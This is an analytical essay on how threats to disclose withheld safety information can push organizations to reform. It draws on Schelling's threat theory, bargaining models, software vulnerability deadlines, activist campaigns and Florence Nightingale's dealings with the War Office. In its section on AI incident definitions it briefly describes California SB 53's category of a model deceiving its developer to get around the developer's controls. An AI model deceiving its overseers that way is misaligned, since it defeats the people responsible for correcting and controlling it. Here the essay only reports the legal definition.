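# Threatened disclosure as leverage for reforming safety practice in organizations

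## What it means to threaten disclosure

Threatened disclosure puts pressure on an organization that keeps safety information from the public. Someone who has the information asks the organization to change a practice and warns that the information will come out if it doesn't. In a hypothetical case, an engineer at a chemical plant has an unpublished test report showing that a relief valve sticks under pressure. She tells the company that the report will go to the press in 60 days unless it replaces the valve.

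The engineer's threat has four parts. One is the withheld information. If a newspaper had already printed the test results, she would have nothing to bargain with. Another part is a holder, a person or body that has the information and could publish it. Here the holder is the engineer, who has a copy of the report. A colleague who had only heard about the test would be in a much weaker position, because the company could deny that it took place.

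She addresses the demand for reform to the target, the organization she wants to change. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, a founding work on the theory of threats, argued that a threat should attach to visible deeds rather than intentions. If she demands a new valve, both sides can inspect it. If she demands that the company "take pressure safety seriously," there is nothing to inspect, and the company could claim on day 59 to have done it.

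The last part is the condition, the word "unless". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* separate two senses of "threat": announcing that harm is coming, and linking the harm to what the other person does so as to change it. Only the second sense applies here. Myerson (2018), in *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, gives the reason in a subtraction. The force of a threat is proportional to the probability of punishment after bad behaviour minus the probability of punishment after good behaviour. If the company puts the chance of publication at 90% should it refuse and 20% should it comply, the difference is 70 points. If it expects 90% either way, the difference is zero, however damaging the report. (What makes a target believe either half, the threat or the promise of silence, is a matter for bargaining models.)

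Suppose day 61 arrives and the old valve is still in place. Schelling observed that a failed threat has lost its purpose, and that the commitment is the only reason left to carry it out. Disclosure differs a little from the punishments he had in mind, because the engineer may still want to publish. Customers or inspectors who read the story might get the valve replaced where she could not. If they do, the replacement is an effect of carried-out disclosure (the publication itself) and not of her threat. Most research on publicity and safety has measured the effect of publication, so that effect needs to be distinguished from the effect of a threat.

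### Acts that resemble it

Changing one detail of the example at a time shows where the boundaries lie.

If the engineer sends the report to a newspaper without first offering the company a condition, she has leaked it, and the company learns of it too late to prevent publication by installing a new valve. She could also announce that she will publish on day 60 whatever the company does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt about unconditional threats of this sort, because a warning may only help the recipient to prepare. That doubt seems too hasty for safety information, since the holder may want the company to prepare. A company that knows the report is coming has a reason to install the new valve first, so that the story can mention it. A date on which the information will come out whether or not anyone has fixed the problem is called a disclosure deadline, and people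 who find flaws in software routinely set them.

The engineer could instead send the report only to the safety inspectorate, which may order a new valve without the public ever hearing about the old one. If the law forbids the company to retaliate against her, her report is a protected disclosure. People use "whistleblowing" for both this and the leak, and neither requires a threat to disclose unless the company acts. A report to government can also remain confidential. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, requires companies to report certain grave incidents to a state office and exempts those reports from the state's public records act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

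Suppose instead that a statute requires every plant to publish all its valve tests once a year, which is mandatory disclosure. Nobody is bargaining, and a new valve can improve next year's result but will not keep last year's out of the record. Brookings' *The Power of Publicity* (2002) traces the idea to the lawyer Louis Brandeis, who in 1913 proposed compulsory publicity as a continuing rather than one-time pressure on business. After a leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed more than 2,000 people in 1984, the US Congress required manufacturers to publish their toxic releases every year, factory by factory. The first figures led some executives to promise cuts of as much as 90% in toxic air releases, and many observers credited the scheme with helping to reduce releases by nearly 50% in ten years. This is respectable evidence that publicity works but little evidence about threats,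 because no company could keep its figures private by cleaning up.

Publicity can also serve as a punishment. An inspector finds the bad valve, fines the company and names it in a press release. Replacing the valve that afternoon won't undo the publicity. Other plants may read the release and check their own valves, but they would be reacting to the prospect of inspection followed by publicity, not to an offer of silence in exchange for repairs.

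The final case differs from the original example only in the demand. The engineer now wants $50,000 for herself. This is blackmail, which has long puzzled legal scholars. *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox* (Levy 2007) explains that disclosing true but damaging information is generally legal, while threatening to disclose it unless somebody pays is generally a crime. Most scholars find that paradoxical, since disclosing the information and asking for money are each lawful on their own. *Why the Paradox of Blackmail Is So Hard to Resolve* (2012) describes a clash between popular intuition, which condemns charging a celebrity to keep a secret, and reasoning that finds nothing wrong with charging for information one could lawfully sell.

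An engineer who demands $50,000 for her silence about an unsafe valve leaves it in place, while one who demands a new valve gets it replaced. The two cases are still uncomfortably similar, because the engineer who gets her new valve also keeps quiet in return, and the people who worked beside the old one for years may never find out it was unsafe. Whether demanding reform instead of money keeps her clear of extortion law is a separate question, with its own legal tests.

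### Threats that nobody states

A threat to disclose is often implicit. When a reporter asks a company for comment, the company learns that publication is near and that the story can still change, even though the reporter has demanded nothing. The company can infer that acting before publication could change what the story says.

In August 2025 Reuters sent Meta questions about an internal document of more than 200 pages that set rules for what the company's chatbots could say. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it, as had its chief ethicist. Global News carried the resulting story, *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* (2025). Meta said that after receiving the questions it had removed the passages allowing chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role-play with children. A spokesman said the company had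 not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged.

This is a weak tacit threat. Reuters was presumably going to run the story anyway, so Meta could not prevent it, but could soften it by removing the worst passages from its rules before publication. That may be why Meta acted on only some of the flagged passages, although the rules on children were also the hardest to defend and, by the company's account, had been a mistake all along.

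A pending request for public records can work similarly. Suppose the inspectorate has a copy of the valve test and a local resident asks for it under a freedom-of-information law. The resident isn't a holder yet but could become one within months, and the company may prefer to replace the valve by then. This works only if someone knows enough to make the request. Brookings notes that people using the US Freedom of Information Act usually needed to know that the information existed and where it was, had to ask for it piece by piece, and often waited months or years.

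### Incidents, near misses and AI developers

The information at stake is often a record of something that went wrong, and the vocabulary for such events is unsettled. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) define an incident as an event that caused harm (a harm event) or could have caused harm but did not (a near miss). They distinguish both from the underlying flaw. In the plant, the sticking valve is a flaw. If it jammed, the event would be a near miss if a backup held and a harm event if someone were scalded. An incident report is a record of either kind of event, made inside the organization or sent to an outside body. The engineer's test report is therefore not strictly an incident report, because no incident has happened yet.

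Wei and Heim add that as of July 2025 there was no consensus on what counts as an AI incident. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* reserves "incident" for actual harm and calls potential harm a "hazard". California's definition is narrower. Under SB 53, in the text that AGORA reproduces, a "critical safety incident" mostly requires death, bodily injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Many near misses would fall outside that definition, so a company may keep them to itself and somebody else might threaten to publish them.

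Here, a frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. SB 53 more precisely defines a "frontier developer" as one that has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A frontier developer that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year is a "large frontier developer" and has additional duties.

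### What would show that a threat worked

Suppose the plant gets its new valve on day 45. The threat may be the reason, or the company may have ordered the valve months earlier or responded to an insurer's complaint. Crediting the threat requires knowing what the company would have done if it had expected the test report to stay secret, which nobody can observe directly.

Accounts of the Meta episode differ on whether the company acted in expectation of publicity or in response to it. Meta says it removed the passages after reporters asked about them but before the story ran. A letter to Meta from the Office of Senator Markey, a US senator, says the company "did not revise them until the Reuters report made them public". The story already reported the removal, which seems to support Meta's account, but it relied on the company's word, and Meta declined to provide the updated document. Neither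 account establishes what Meta would have done if no reporter had contacted it, because a company that calls the passages erroneous can always say it would have caught them eventually.

A comparison group is the obvious remedy. Peisakhin and Pinto (2010), in *Is transparency an effective anti‐corruption strategy?*, set one up in New Delhi, where poor residents often had to bribe officials to get ration cards for cheap food. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Shine a light*, about 100 slum dwellers applied for cards in four groups. One group paid a $20 bribe through a middleman. Another followed up with a 25-cent request under India's new Right to Information Act, asking about the application's status and the average processing time. A third attached a letter of support from a local nonprofit, and the last did nothing extra. Cards took an average of 82 days with a bribe and 120 with an information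 request. Most people in the other two groups were still waiting after a year.

The results for the group with letters suggest that something about having to account in writing for the delay moved the officials, not outside attention alone. It is less certain that they feared exposure, because the request also created a legal duty to look up the file and answer. The groups were also small, and a ration card is a routine service owed to one person, which is very different from a costly change in safety practice. Still, the study is unusual in testing a tacit threat against a proper baseline.

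Successful threats also leave little evidence outside experiments. *Insights from 'The Strategy of Conflict'*, an essay on Schelling's book, points out that a successful threat is never carried out, whereas a successful promise has to be kept. The engineer's bargain contains both a threat to publish and a promise not to. If the company complies, she doesn't carry out the threat, and she keeps the promise by continuing not to publish.

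Some invented numbers show what this does to the evidence. A hundred plants have bad valves, and a hundred engineers have test reports. If every company expected secrecy, 30 would replace the valve anyway. Under threat, 55 replace it within the 60 days, and the press prints nothing. The engineers publish the reports on the remaining 45 plants, and 9 of those then give in. A researcher working from newspapers finds 45 cases and 9 reforms, a success rate of 20%, which is worse than the 30% that secrecy would have produced. In fact the threats raised the rate of replacement by 25 percentage points before a single story ran. (Counting all 55 as successes would be wrong as well, since 30 of them needed no threat.)

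Scholars of economic sanctions faced the same problem. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, reasoned that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede before they start, so most successes should come from threats that are never carried out. His statistical analysis of sanctions with economic or regulatory aims strongly supported this. Nooruddin (2002) calls the problem "strategic censoring". He modelled the decision to impose sanctions together with their success and found that the unmeasured factors that lead to imposition are associated with less success, which means that the cases that reach imposition are disproportionately the hard ones.

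The analogy to sanctions needs some care because the standard explanation for why threatened sanctions succeed may be wrong, even if the successes are real. Morgan and Kobayashi (2021), in *Talking to the Hand*, accept that sanctions frequently work at the threat stage, but their tests found no support for the idea that governments respond to each other's costs and stakes in the way bargaining theory implies.

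The problem is also probably worse for disclosure, because publication can't be undone. The model that Morgan and Kobayashi tested leaves out, as peculiar, targets that would give in to avoid sanctions but would rather hold out once sanctions had begun. Such targets make sense only if the damage is more or less irreversible, and governments can lift sanctions. But once a newspaper has reported a company's bad valve, the company has lost much of what it would have complied to protect. Unless customers or inspectors add pressure of their own, it has less reason to comply than it had before the story ran. If such targets are common, published cases will look even less successful than imposed sanctions do.

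Some of the successful threats that do reach the record came from someone who was going to publish regardless, as with the questions to Meta. Others become known because private letters survive and an archive opens, or because one of the parties later tells the story. It then matters a good deal which party tells it, because a holder has every reason to credit the threat for the new valve, and the company has every reason to say the valve was already on order.

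## What bargaining models predict

When the engineer's letter arrives, the chemical company has to work out which answer will cost it less. A simple bargaining model needs five numbers for this:

- R, the cost of the reform
- D, the company's loss if the report comes out and it has not reformed
- d, its loss if the report comes out after it has reformed
- q, the chance of exposure if it refuses
- r, the chance of exposure if it complies

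A company that complies pays R for certain and still runs some risk of exposure, so it expects to lose R + r·d. A company that refuses saves the cost of reform and expects to lose q·D. It complies when

R + r·d < q·D

Suppose the plant has many valves of the bad design, and replacing them all would cost $10 million. Exposure would cost the company $40 million with the old valves in place and $20 million with new ones. The company estimates a 50% chance of exposure if it refuses to replace them and a 20% chance if it complies. The expected cost of complying is $10 million + 0.2 × $20 million = $14 million, and the expected cost of refusing is 0.5 × $40 million = $20 million, so the company replaces the valves.

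Now suppose the company comes to suspect that the engineer will probably publish even if it complies, and raises r to 0.6. Complying then costs 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 22, while refusing still costs 20, so the company refuses. It also refuses if r stays at 0.2 but it thinks she may be bluffing and lowers q to 0.3, because refusing then costs 12 and complying costs 14. An outsider would see the same refusal whether the company doubted her promise of silence or her threat.

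The threat contributes only what it adds to q. If the company had seen a 10% chance of a leak before any letter came, whether or not it replaced the valves, replacing them would have cost 12 and waiting 4, so it would have waited.

Myerson's formula, in which the force of a threat depends on q minus r, applies when exposure hurts the company equally with or without reform. If reform reduces the harm from exposure, a threat can work even when publication is certain either way. If q and r are both 1, for example, the company loses 10 + 20 = 30 by reforming and 40 by refusing, so it complies.

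### Believing the threat

The engineer wants the company to do something it isn't doing. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter on military coercion, Schelling calls using a threat for this purpose "compellence" and distinguishes it from deterrence, which is meant only to keep the other side from acting. He focuses mostly on threats that commit the person making them to an act they might prefer to avoid when the time comes.

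Publishing after a refusal is often such an act. The engineer may lose her job, and she would use up her leverage. If the secret is a software flaw, publication also tells attackers about it while users are still unprotected. A company that understands this may expect her to relent on day 60 and give it "one more chance", a phrase Schelling borrows from his children.

Schelling's remedy is to give up the ability to relent. A soldier who burns the bridge behind him can't retreat, so his enemy can't expect him to. The engineer could leave the report with a newspaper that will print it on day 60 unless she calls. An organization that handles many such reports could publish every one after the same interval, so that a single exception would weaken all its later threats. A threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the engineer more than it would hurt the company, just as the pedestrian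 in Schelling's example can stop trucks by walking out in front of them.

Fixing the deadline in advance helps because she makes the hard decision before the company can plead for more time. Schelling thinks a compellent threat needs a deadline, since "otherwise tomorrow never comes." The deadline must leave the company enough time to comply, but not so much that compliance becomes unnecessary. If new valves take 90 days to arrive, a 60-day deadline can work only if she will accept a signed purchase order. A deadline that she has already extended twice probably does little to raise q.

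### Believing the promise

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, Schelling argues that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance, which may be implicit, that the victim can avoid the harm by complying. In the plant, this assurance is the company's reason to expect r to be low.

Assurance is unusually difficult when the threat is to disclose information. Schelling's rule is that the threatened action must be one that can stop or reverse when the other side gives in. A boycott can stop, but an engineer who deletes her copy of the test report can't prove that no other copy exists, and she can't forget what it contained. She could come back next year with a demand about the boilers. Schelling describes the same worry when one side demands that the other retreat a mile, and the other fears a demand for a second mile. He sees few ways to settle it beforehand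 except a long record of keeping one's word. A newspaper may have such a record, but an insider who threatens her employer once in her career does not.

The engineer's copy of the information frightens the company, but it also has a legitimate use. Some reforms, such as inspecting every valve each month, take sustained effort. Schelling points out that a compellent threat in such cases needs a pledge, a hostage or the ability to start again. If the engineer really could hand the information back, the company could stop inspecting as soon as she did.

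Steps that make the threat of disclosure more credible often make the promise of silence less credible. For example, a newspaper holding the report for her may print it even if the reform is made. In the worked example, each percentage point added to q makes refusal $400,000 more expensive, while each point added to r makes compliance $200,000 more expensive. She can therefore give up nearly two points of assurance for one point of credibility and still strengthen the incentive to comply. This depends on reform halving the damage from disclosure. If the report were about workers the valves had already scalded, new valves might barely reduce that damage, so d would be close to D and she could give up much less assurance for each point of credibility.

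### Fighting the holder

The company's third choice is to spend money on keeping the report secret or casting doubt on it. It could seek a court order, hire an expert to attack the test method, or discredit the engineer. Retaliation against people who hold damaging information is common enough that the evidence on it needs separate treatment.

Suppose $5 million of such effort cuts the chance of damaging exposure from 50% to 20%. The expected cost of fighting is then $5 million + 0.2 × $40 million = $13 million. Complying would cost $14 million, so a company that would have replaced the valves now hires lawyers instead. If the engineer had asked for a smaller reform costing $8 million, complying would have cost $12 million in total, and the company would have agreed.

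Fighting can also increase the loss from exposure. If the public would learn of the cover-up as well as the valves, and this raised the loss from 40 to 60, fighting would cost 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17, and compliance would again be the cheapest option. Holders therefore have some interest in recording how the target responds to them.

### Deadlines and the software vendor

Researchers have worked out the effect of a disclosure deadline most fully for software. Someone who finds an exploitable flaw tells the vendor (the company that makes the software) and gives it a protected period to release a fix, called a patch, before the flaw is published. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) models a vendor that decides when to release the patch and a social planner that sets the protected period. The planner represents bodies such as CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates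 reports of flaws and can use publication to influence vendors.

The vendor minimizes the cost of the patch plus the share of its customers' losses that it bears itself, for instance through lost business. Let C(t) be the cost of having a patch ready on day t. Rushing is expensive, so C falls as t rises, but by less with each extra day. Let ℓ be the customers' loss per day without a patch and s the vendor's share of it. Waiting one more day saves the vendor −C′(t) and costs it s·ℓ. It stops waiting when the two are equal:

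−C′(t) = s·ℓ

Since s is less than 1, the vendor waits longer than its customers would like. Publication raises ℓ because more attackers then know about the flaw. Each day of delay therefore costs the vendor more, and because the savings from delay shrink over time, the vendor sooner reaches the point where the two are equal. A vendor that knows the publication date in advance also has a reason to finish the patch before losses jump on that day, so the threat speeds up the patch before anything is published.

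Some invented figures illustrate the size of the effect. A patch costs $3.6 million divided by the number of days it takes. Customers lose $4,000 a day while the flaw is secret, because a few attackers find it themselves, and $9,000 a day between publication and the patch. The vendor bears a quarter of those losses.

| Date of publication | Patch released | Cost to vendor | Cost of patch plus all customer losses |
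|---|---|---|---|
| none | day 60 | 120 | 300 |
| day 40 | day 40 | 130 | 250 |
| day 30 | day 40 | 142.5 | 300 |

Without a deadline, the vendor takes 60 days to fix the flaw, though it would take 30 if it bore all the losses. The planner can't get it to finish by day 30. The vendor bears only a quarter of the losses, so even with the flaw public, finishing before day 40 isn't worthwhile for it. A 30-day deadline would therefore leave customers exposed for ten days, and the total cost would be as high as with no deadline. If the vendor must set its schedule in advance and thinks there is only an even chance that the planner will publish on day 40, it will aim to finish around day 47.

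Arora and colleagues conclude more generally that vendors typically patch more slowly than is best for society, and that the planner should shorten the protected period to push them, sometimes until the patch and the publication coincide. They also address the objection that rushed patches are worse, finding that a longer period does not always produce a better patch. In another version of the model, some users can protect themselves with a workaround, such as turning off the faulty feature. This gives the planner more leverage and justifies a shorter period, but it can raise the total cost because other users can't use the workaround.

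Two differences limit how far this result applies to the chemical plant. The planner's deadline needs no promise of silence, because q and r are both 1. The planner also cares about everyone's losses, whereas an actual holder may want credit for the discovery or want to punish the company, and may choose a date that suits those aims. Testing whether vendors speed up as predicted requires data on patching times.

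### Why silence does not already give the company away

The analysis so far assumes that D is large, meaning that customers would learn something worse from the report than they already believed. A classic result in economics gives a reason to doubt this assumption. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) traces the result to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. A sender can withhold evidence but cannot falsify it, and a receiver draws conclusions from both what the sender shows and what the sender leaves out.

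Suppose four plants make valves that score 90, 70, 50 and 30 in tests, and customers know each plant has a score. If all four keep quiet, customers assume each plant scores the average, 60. The plants with 90 and 70 do better by publishing. Customers then know that the silent plants average 40, so the plant with 50 publishes as well. Only the worst plant is left, and customers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this process unraveling.

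If unraveling were complete, threatened disclosure would be useless. The engineer at the worst plant would be threatening to reveal what everyone had already inferred from the company's silence, so the company would lose nothing more if she revealed it. Her leverage therefore depends on whatever stops customers from making that inference.

Ali and colleagues list several obstacles from earlier work: receivers may not know whether the sender has any evidence, disclosure may be costly, or receivers may be naive. The first seems the most relevant to safety secrets, because outsiders rarely know which tests a company has run. A silent company may be hiding a bad result or may have no result, so customers who assume the worst would be unfair to companies that have none. Hummel, Morgan and Stocken (2017), in *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty*, show in a general model that full truth-telling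 is no longer an equilibrium when there is uncertainty about what the sender knows.

Experimental evidence supports the idea that receivers can be naive. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) had people play a simple version of the game in a laboratory. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld the rest, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback on their guesses. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. The public rarely gets that kind of feedback about a chemical plant, because most plants that withhold safety information never have an accident that people could learn from.

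Ali and colleagues describe another obstacle to unraveling, which requires that some sender in every silent group would gain by separating itself from the rest. Sometimes none would, because the receiver would use full information against it. In one of their applications, two parties bargain over a policy that one of them can veto. If the party with the veto proves exactly which policies it would accept, the other proposes one that it is barely willing to accept. A company negotiating a voluntary safety standard might withhold its test data and costs for the same reason, even if they contained nothing shameful.

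Given these obstacles, the engineer might do better with a smaller threat than full publication. She could reveal only that the company tested its valves in March and has not released the result. Customers who had doubted that any evidence existed could then ask for it, and continued silence would look much worse. But part of D would already have fallen on the company, so her remaining threat to publish the full report would have less force.

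### Which targets activists choose

Unlike the engineer, who already worked at her target, organized activists can choose which company to pressure. *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy* (Baron and Diermeier, 2005) models how they choose. Its main example is the Rainforest Action Network (RAN), a US group that pressures companies over logging, finance and climate change.

In the model, a campaign consists of a demand, a reward if the company concedes, and a harm, such as demonstrations or damage to its brand, if it refuses. The company concedes if the profit it would give up is no greater than the sum of the reward and the harm. This condition resembles the compliance inequality, with q·D − r·d as the harm and little or no reward. Baron and Diermeier observe that the bargain is similar to extortion, because the campaign leaves the company worse off whether or not it concedes.

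The activist doesn't know whether a company is responsive or will refuse on principle. Let p be the probability that it is responsive. Delivering harm costs the activist money, but only if the company refuses, so a high p makes large threats cheap. In the paper's worked example the best level of harm to threaten is

h = p·γ / (2·η·β·(1 − p))

where γ is how much the activist values an improvement, η is what the improvement costs the company, and β reflects the cost of delivering harm. Raising p from 50% to 80% quadruples the threatened harm, and the demand rises with it. Companies that seem likely to give in therefore face the more aggressive campaigns.

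The activist gains most from a company that is responsive, cheap to harm and cheap to change, which need not be the company with the worst practices. When RAN wanted a US carmaker for its climate campaign it chose Ford, although General Motors had opposed climate measures more strongly. Ford had a single prominent brand to attack, while General Motors spread its sales over many. Ford's chairman had supported environmental causes, and other groups were already campaigning against the company. (Ford also had the lowest average fuel economy of the US carmakers, a factor on which the model makes no clear prediction.)

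Industrial companies are harder to hurt because the public doesn't buy from them directly, so RAN reached loggers through their customers. After Home Depot agreed to phase out old-growth timber, RAN prepared a campaign against Lowe's, a rival chain, which conceded before any advertisements ran. This comes close to a threat succeeding without being carried out, but it is an imperfect example because Lowe's had just watched a larger competitor give in, and the account covers RAN's reasoning much more fully than the retailer's. Baron (2016), in *Self‐Regulation and the Market for Activism*, writes that such campaigns exposed a large new set of companies to pressure, and that more of them began regulating themselves to avoid becoming targets.

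If activists pick the companies most likely to concede, their campaigns will succeed more often than campaigns against companies in general would. The censoring that Nooruddin found in sanctions lowers the observed success rate by leaving the hard cases in the visible record. A study that counts campaigns could have both biases, and it would be difficult to tell which was larger.

The assurance problem also arises in Baron and Diermeier's work. A company might reform early to avoid a campaign, but if the activist can't commit to leaving it alone, the activist can accept the improvement and demand more. A company that expects this won't reform early. A good reputation helps the activist here, although one group's restraint doesn't bind other groups. Activists acquire reputations more easily than companies do because they run many campaigns, while most companies face few.

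When an activist is certain to campaign against one of two companies, each tries to look like the less attractive target, and this competition can produce more reform than a campaign against either would have. But a company that expects to face activists repeatedly may try to build a reputation for toughness by fighting lawsuits and regulators when it would otherwise have settled, in which case the possibility of a threat makes its conduct worse.

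Greedy demands also provoke resistance. In a version of the model where companies can fight, an activist that always takes as much as it can raises its demand until conceding is as bad for the company as suffering the full harm. A little resistance gives the company some chance of escaping that harm, so it always prefers to fight. Only an activist that can commit to asking for less gets an immediate concession. In RAN's campaign against the big banks, Citigroup resisted for three years before it gave in, JP Morgan Chase resisted for one, and Bank of America conceded at once.

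A threat to disclose differs from a campaign mainly in what one must spend or risk to carry it out. RAN budgeted about $1 million a year for three to five years per campaign. The engineer can publish a test report for almost no money, but she can do it only once, and it may end her career. Under the model, we would expect holders who have little to lose to make large demands, and perhaps to meet more resistance from their targets.

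### Conditions to test

The models give nine conditions that evidence could support or contradict.

1. Targets comply more often when they expect publication to follow a refusal. A holder with documents, a fixed date and a record of publishing should do better than one without them.
2. Targets comply more often when they expect compliance to prevent, delay or soften publication. Threats from holders who seem certain to publish anyway should fail unless reform makes the story much milder.
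3. When publication is certain, a target reforms beforehand only if the reform reduces its loss from exposure by more than the reform costs.
4. Cheap reforms come first. A target facing several demands will meet those that cost it little and resist the rest.
5. A deadline brings reform forward, with many reforms arriving just before the date. If the deadline is too short, the date passes with the problem unfixed and the public exposed to it.
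6. Where suppressing the information or discrediting the holder is cheap and likely to succeed, targets do that instead of reforming.
7. Threats have more force when outsiders don't already assume the worst, for example because they don't know that the evidence exists.
8. Holders who can choose their targets choose responsive and visible ones, so the success rate of actual threats overstates what threats would do to other organizations.
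9. Organizations that nobody has threatened reform in advance if they expect this to spare them, and hold back if they expect it to invite further demands.

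## Florence Nightingale and the British army, 1856 to 1861

Florence Nightingale led the nurses in the British army's hospitals in Turkey during the Crimean War. She came home in August 1856 wanting to reform how the army looked after its soldiers' health. Some months later, with the government stalling, she wrote in a letter that in three months she would publish her experience of the war unless there had been "a fair and tangible pledge" of reform. The threat was aimed at Lord Panmure, the Secretary of State for War, and reforms followed, but she had addressed the letter to someone else.

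The main source for this episode is Sir Edward Cook's *Life of Florence Nightingale* (1913), available on Project Gutenberg. Cook worked from Nightingale's papers, so the account mostly gives her side.

### What she could publish

Of the 97,864 men Britain sent to the Crimean War, 22,182 died, only 2,755 of them killed outright in the fighting. In *Florence Nightingale and her Crimean War Statistics* (2014), Lynn McDonald, who edited Nightingale's collected works, takes these French figures from an official report of 1865. About half the deaths came in the first winter, when Britain lost 10,989 of 47,749 men. In the second winter it lost 606 of 27,384, or about 2%, while the French death rate rose from about 12% to 20%.

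The British death rate began to fall in March 1855, after the government sent out a Sanitary Commission of civilian experts with power to act as well as report. *The real goods and the oversell* (McDonald, 2020) describes them carting away filth and clearing dead horses from the water supply. Nightingale did not threaten anyone until well over a year later, so her threat did not cause the fall. But the fall gave her an argument, because it suggested that most of the earlier deaths had been preventable.

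Nightingale then compared death rates among soldiers in barracks in Britain with civilian mortality tables, which William Farr, the leading medical statistician of the day, had discussed with her. Soldiers aged 20 to 35 were dying in peacetime at nearly twice the civilian rate. She wrote that the army might as well take 1,100 men a year out on Salisbury Plain and shoot them.

The data were not secret in the way an unpublished test report is. As McDonald points out, Nightingale did not collect them herself. She used official statistics, and Farr's office prepared some of the tables. In 1858 the Army Medical Department published its own Crimean figures in two volumes, 1,040 pages long, with no analysis of how high the death rates were or how to lower them. The public lacked the comparison with civilians and Nightingale's own testimony, and she was so famous that the newspapers would certainly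 have printed both.

### Panmure agrees and then waits

In September 1856 Nightingale went to Scotland, where she met Queen Victoria and Prince Albert at Balmoral. Panmure followed in October. He agreed in principle to a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, and to her writing a report for the government. Colonel Lefroy, an ally inside the War Office, had suggested that she either write a confidential report or give evidence before a commission, and she now seemed to have both. Lefroy had preferred the commission because he feared a confidential report would not attract enough publicity.

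On 16 November Panmure spent three hours with Nightingale settling who would sit on the Commission. About a week later Sidney Herbert, the politician who had sent her to Turkey, agreed to chair it on certain conditions. The government then did very little for five months. Panmure had gout, and his officials and Dr Andrew Smith, the head of the Army Medical Department, tried to narrow the inquiry so that its recommendations would be harmless. Panmure did not formally ask for Nightingale's report until February 1857. According to *Florence Nightingale and European wars* (McDonald, 2007), he asked for a "précis", and she eventually produced 567 pages with substantial additions.

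She made her three-month threat at some point during this delay, but Cook gives no date for it. If she wrote at the beginning of February, the royal warrant that set up the Commission on 5 May came almost exactly at her deadline. If she wrote in early December, the deadline passed about two months before the warrant and she published nothing.

She also asked only for a pledge of reform, not the reforms themselves, and a pledge would be easy for Panmure to give. The word "tangible" at least let both sides check whether he had given it, since it meant something like a signed warrant rather than a minister's agreement in principle.

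### Who received the threat

Nightingale addressed the letter to Herbert, her closest ally. Cook calls it one of her letters of "incitement" to him, and incitement may have been its whole purpose. If so, she was telling Herbert to press Panmure harder or she would go to the public herself. Herbert was more patient than she was. She had wanted him to give up the chairmanship at once unless Panmure ended the delays, but he and her other friends had talked her out of it. In October 1857 she told another ally, Sir John McNeill, that Herbert's honour was at stake and that this gave them a hold on him. A month later she told McNeill that it only remained "to keep Mr. Herbert up to the point."

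Herbert could have repeated the threat to Panmure, but Cook does not say that he did. Cook infers that Panmure "must have been conscious" of Nightingale's influence over the press and the public, and he also guesses at what she said when Panmure visited her in December 1856. A letter in which Panmure worried about her publishing would settle whether he knew of the threat. Cook, who also drew on Panmure's published papers, quotes no such letter in his account of these months.

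The inference is still sensible. Panmure had seen Nightingale's name in every newspaper, as McNeill remarked in September 1856, adding that it was up to Panmure whether she became a colleague or an opponent. Panmure knew she was writing a report because he had asked for it, and he could work out what she might do with it if he disappointed her. The documents therefore support the view that Panmure could infer a threat, but they do not show that he received the explicit one.

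Lytton Strachey's *Eminent Victorians* (1918) would give most readers a different impression. Strachey quotes the same sentence without saying to whom Nightingale wrote it, then asks, "Who could face that?" In his telling, the faintest hint of an appeal to public opinion made Panmure agree to anything. Strachey lists Cook's *Life* first in his bibliography and cites no document showing that Panmure saw the letter, so his version is not independent evidence that the threat reached Panmure.

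### Whether she would have published

Nightingale had reason to hesitate, because a full account of the war might have embarrassed Herbert, who had been a minister when it began. She worried about this when the Commission wanted her to give evidence, although Herbert urged her to tell the whole truth.

Hugh Small gave a more dramatic account of Nightingale's state of mind in a 1998 book. As McDonald summarizes it, Farr's data showed Nightingale after the war that she was responsible for the high death rate at her own hospital, and she broke down from guilt. If that were true, publishing the figures would have exposed evidence against herself, and her threat to do so would look much more like a bluff.

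McDonald replies that the published figures cannot show that Nightingale's hospital was the worst, because for most months they combined up to six buildings at Scutari, where she worked. In February 1855, when Koulali was counted separately, it had 302 deaths to 581 cases treated (52%), against 1,027 to 2,531 (41%) at Scutari. Nightingale was not in charge of Koulali. McDonald also argues that Nightingale was too busy writing reports to have had a breakdown. This is less convincing, since the letters Cook prints show her working furiously while very ill. In September 1857 her aunt reported that she slept no more than two hours a night. But her doctors blamed her illness on overwork, and McDonald finds no hard evidence for Small's story about guilt.

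She had certainly prepared to publish. Her report was more than half finished when the government appointed the Commission, and its main part was ready for the press by August 1857. She then held it back, even from private readers, so that it would not come out before the Commission's own report, as Cook explains. Eventually she printed it at her own expense under the title *Notes on Matters Affecting the Health, Efficiency and Hospital Administration of the British Army*. She circulated it widely with a covering note telling readers not to quote it. (McDonald's 2020 article says she "published" the *Notes* in 1858, but her 2014 lecture calls them privately circulated, which agrees with Cook.)

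The Commission's report gave the public a version of her evidence, which McDonald calls tame beside the *Notes*, with hardly a name in it. This was in effect a milder disclosure for the government, since it included Nightingale's statistics but not her account of who had failed. It is harder to say whether she was keeping her side of a bargain, because she also had Herbert to protect and no longer needed a public campaign once practical reforms were under way.

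### Other reasons to appoint the Commission

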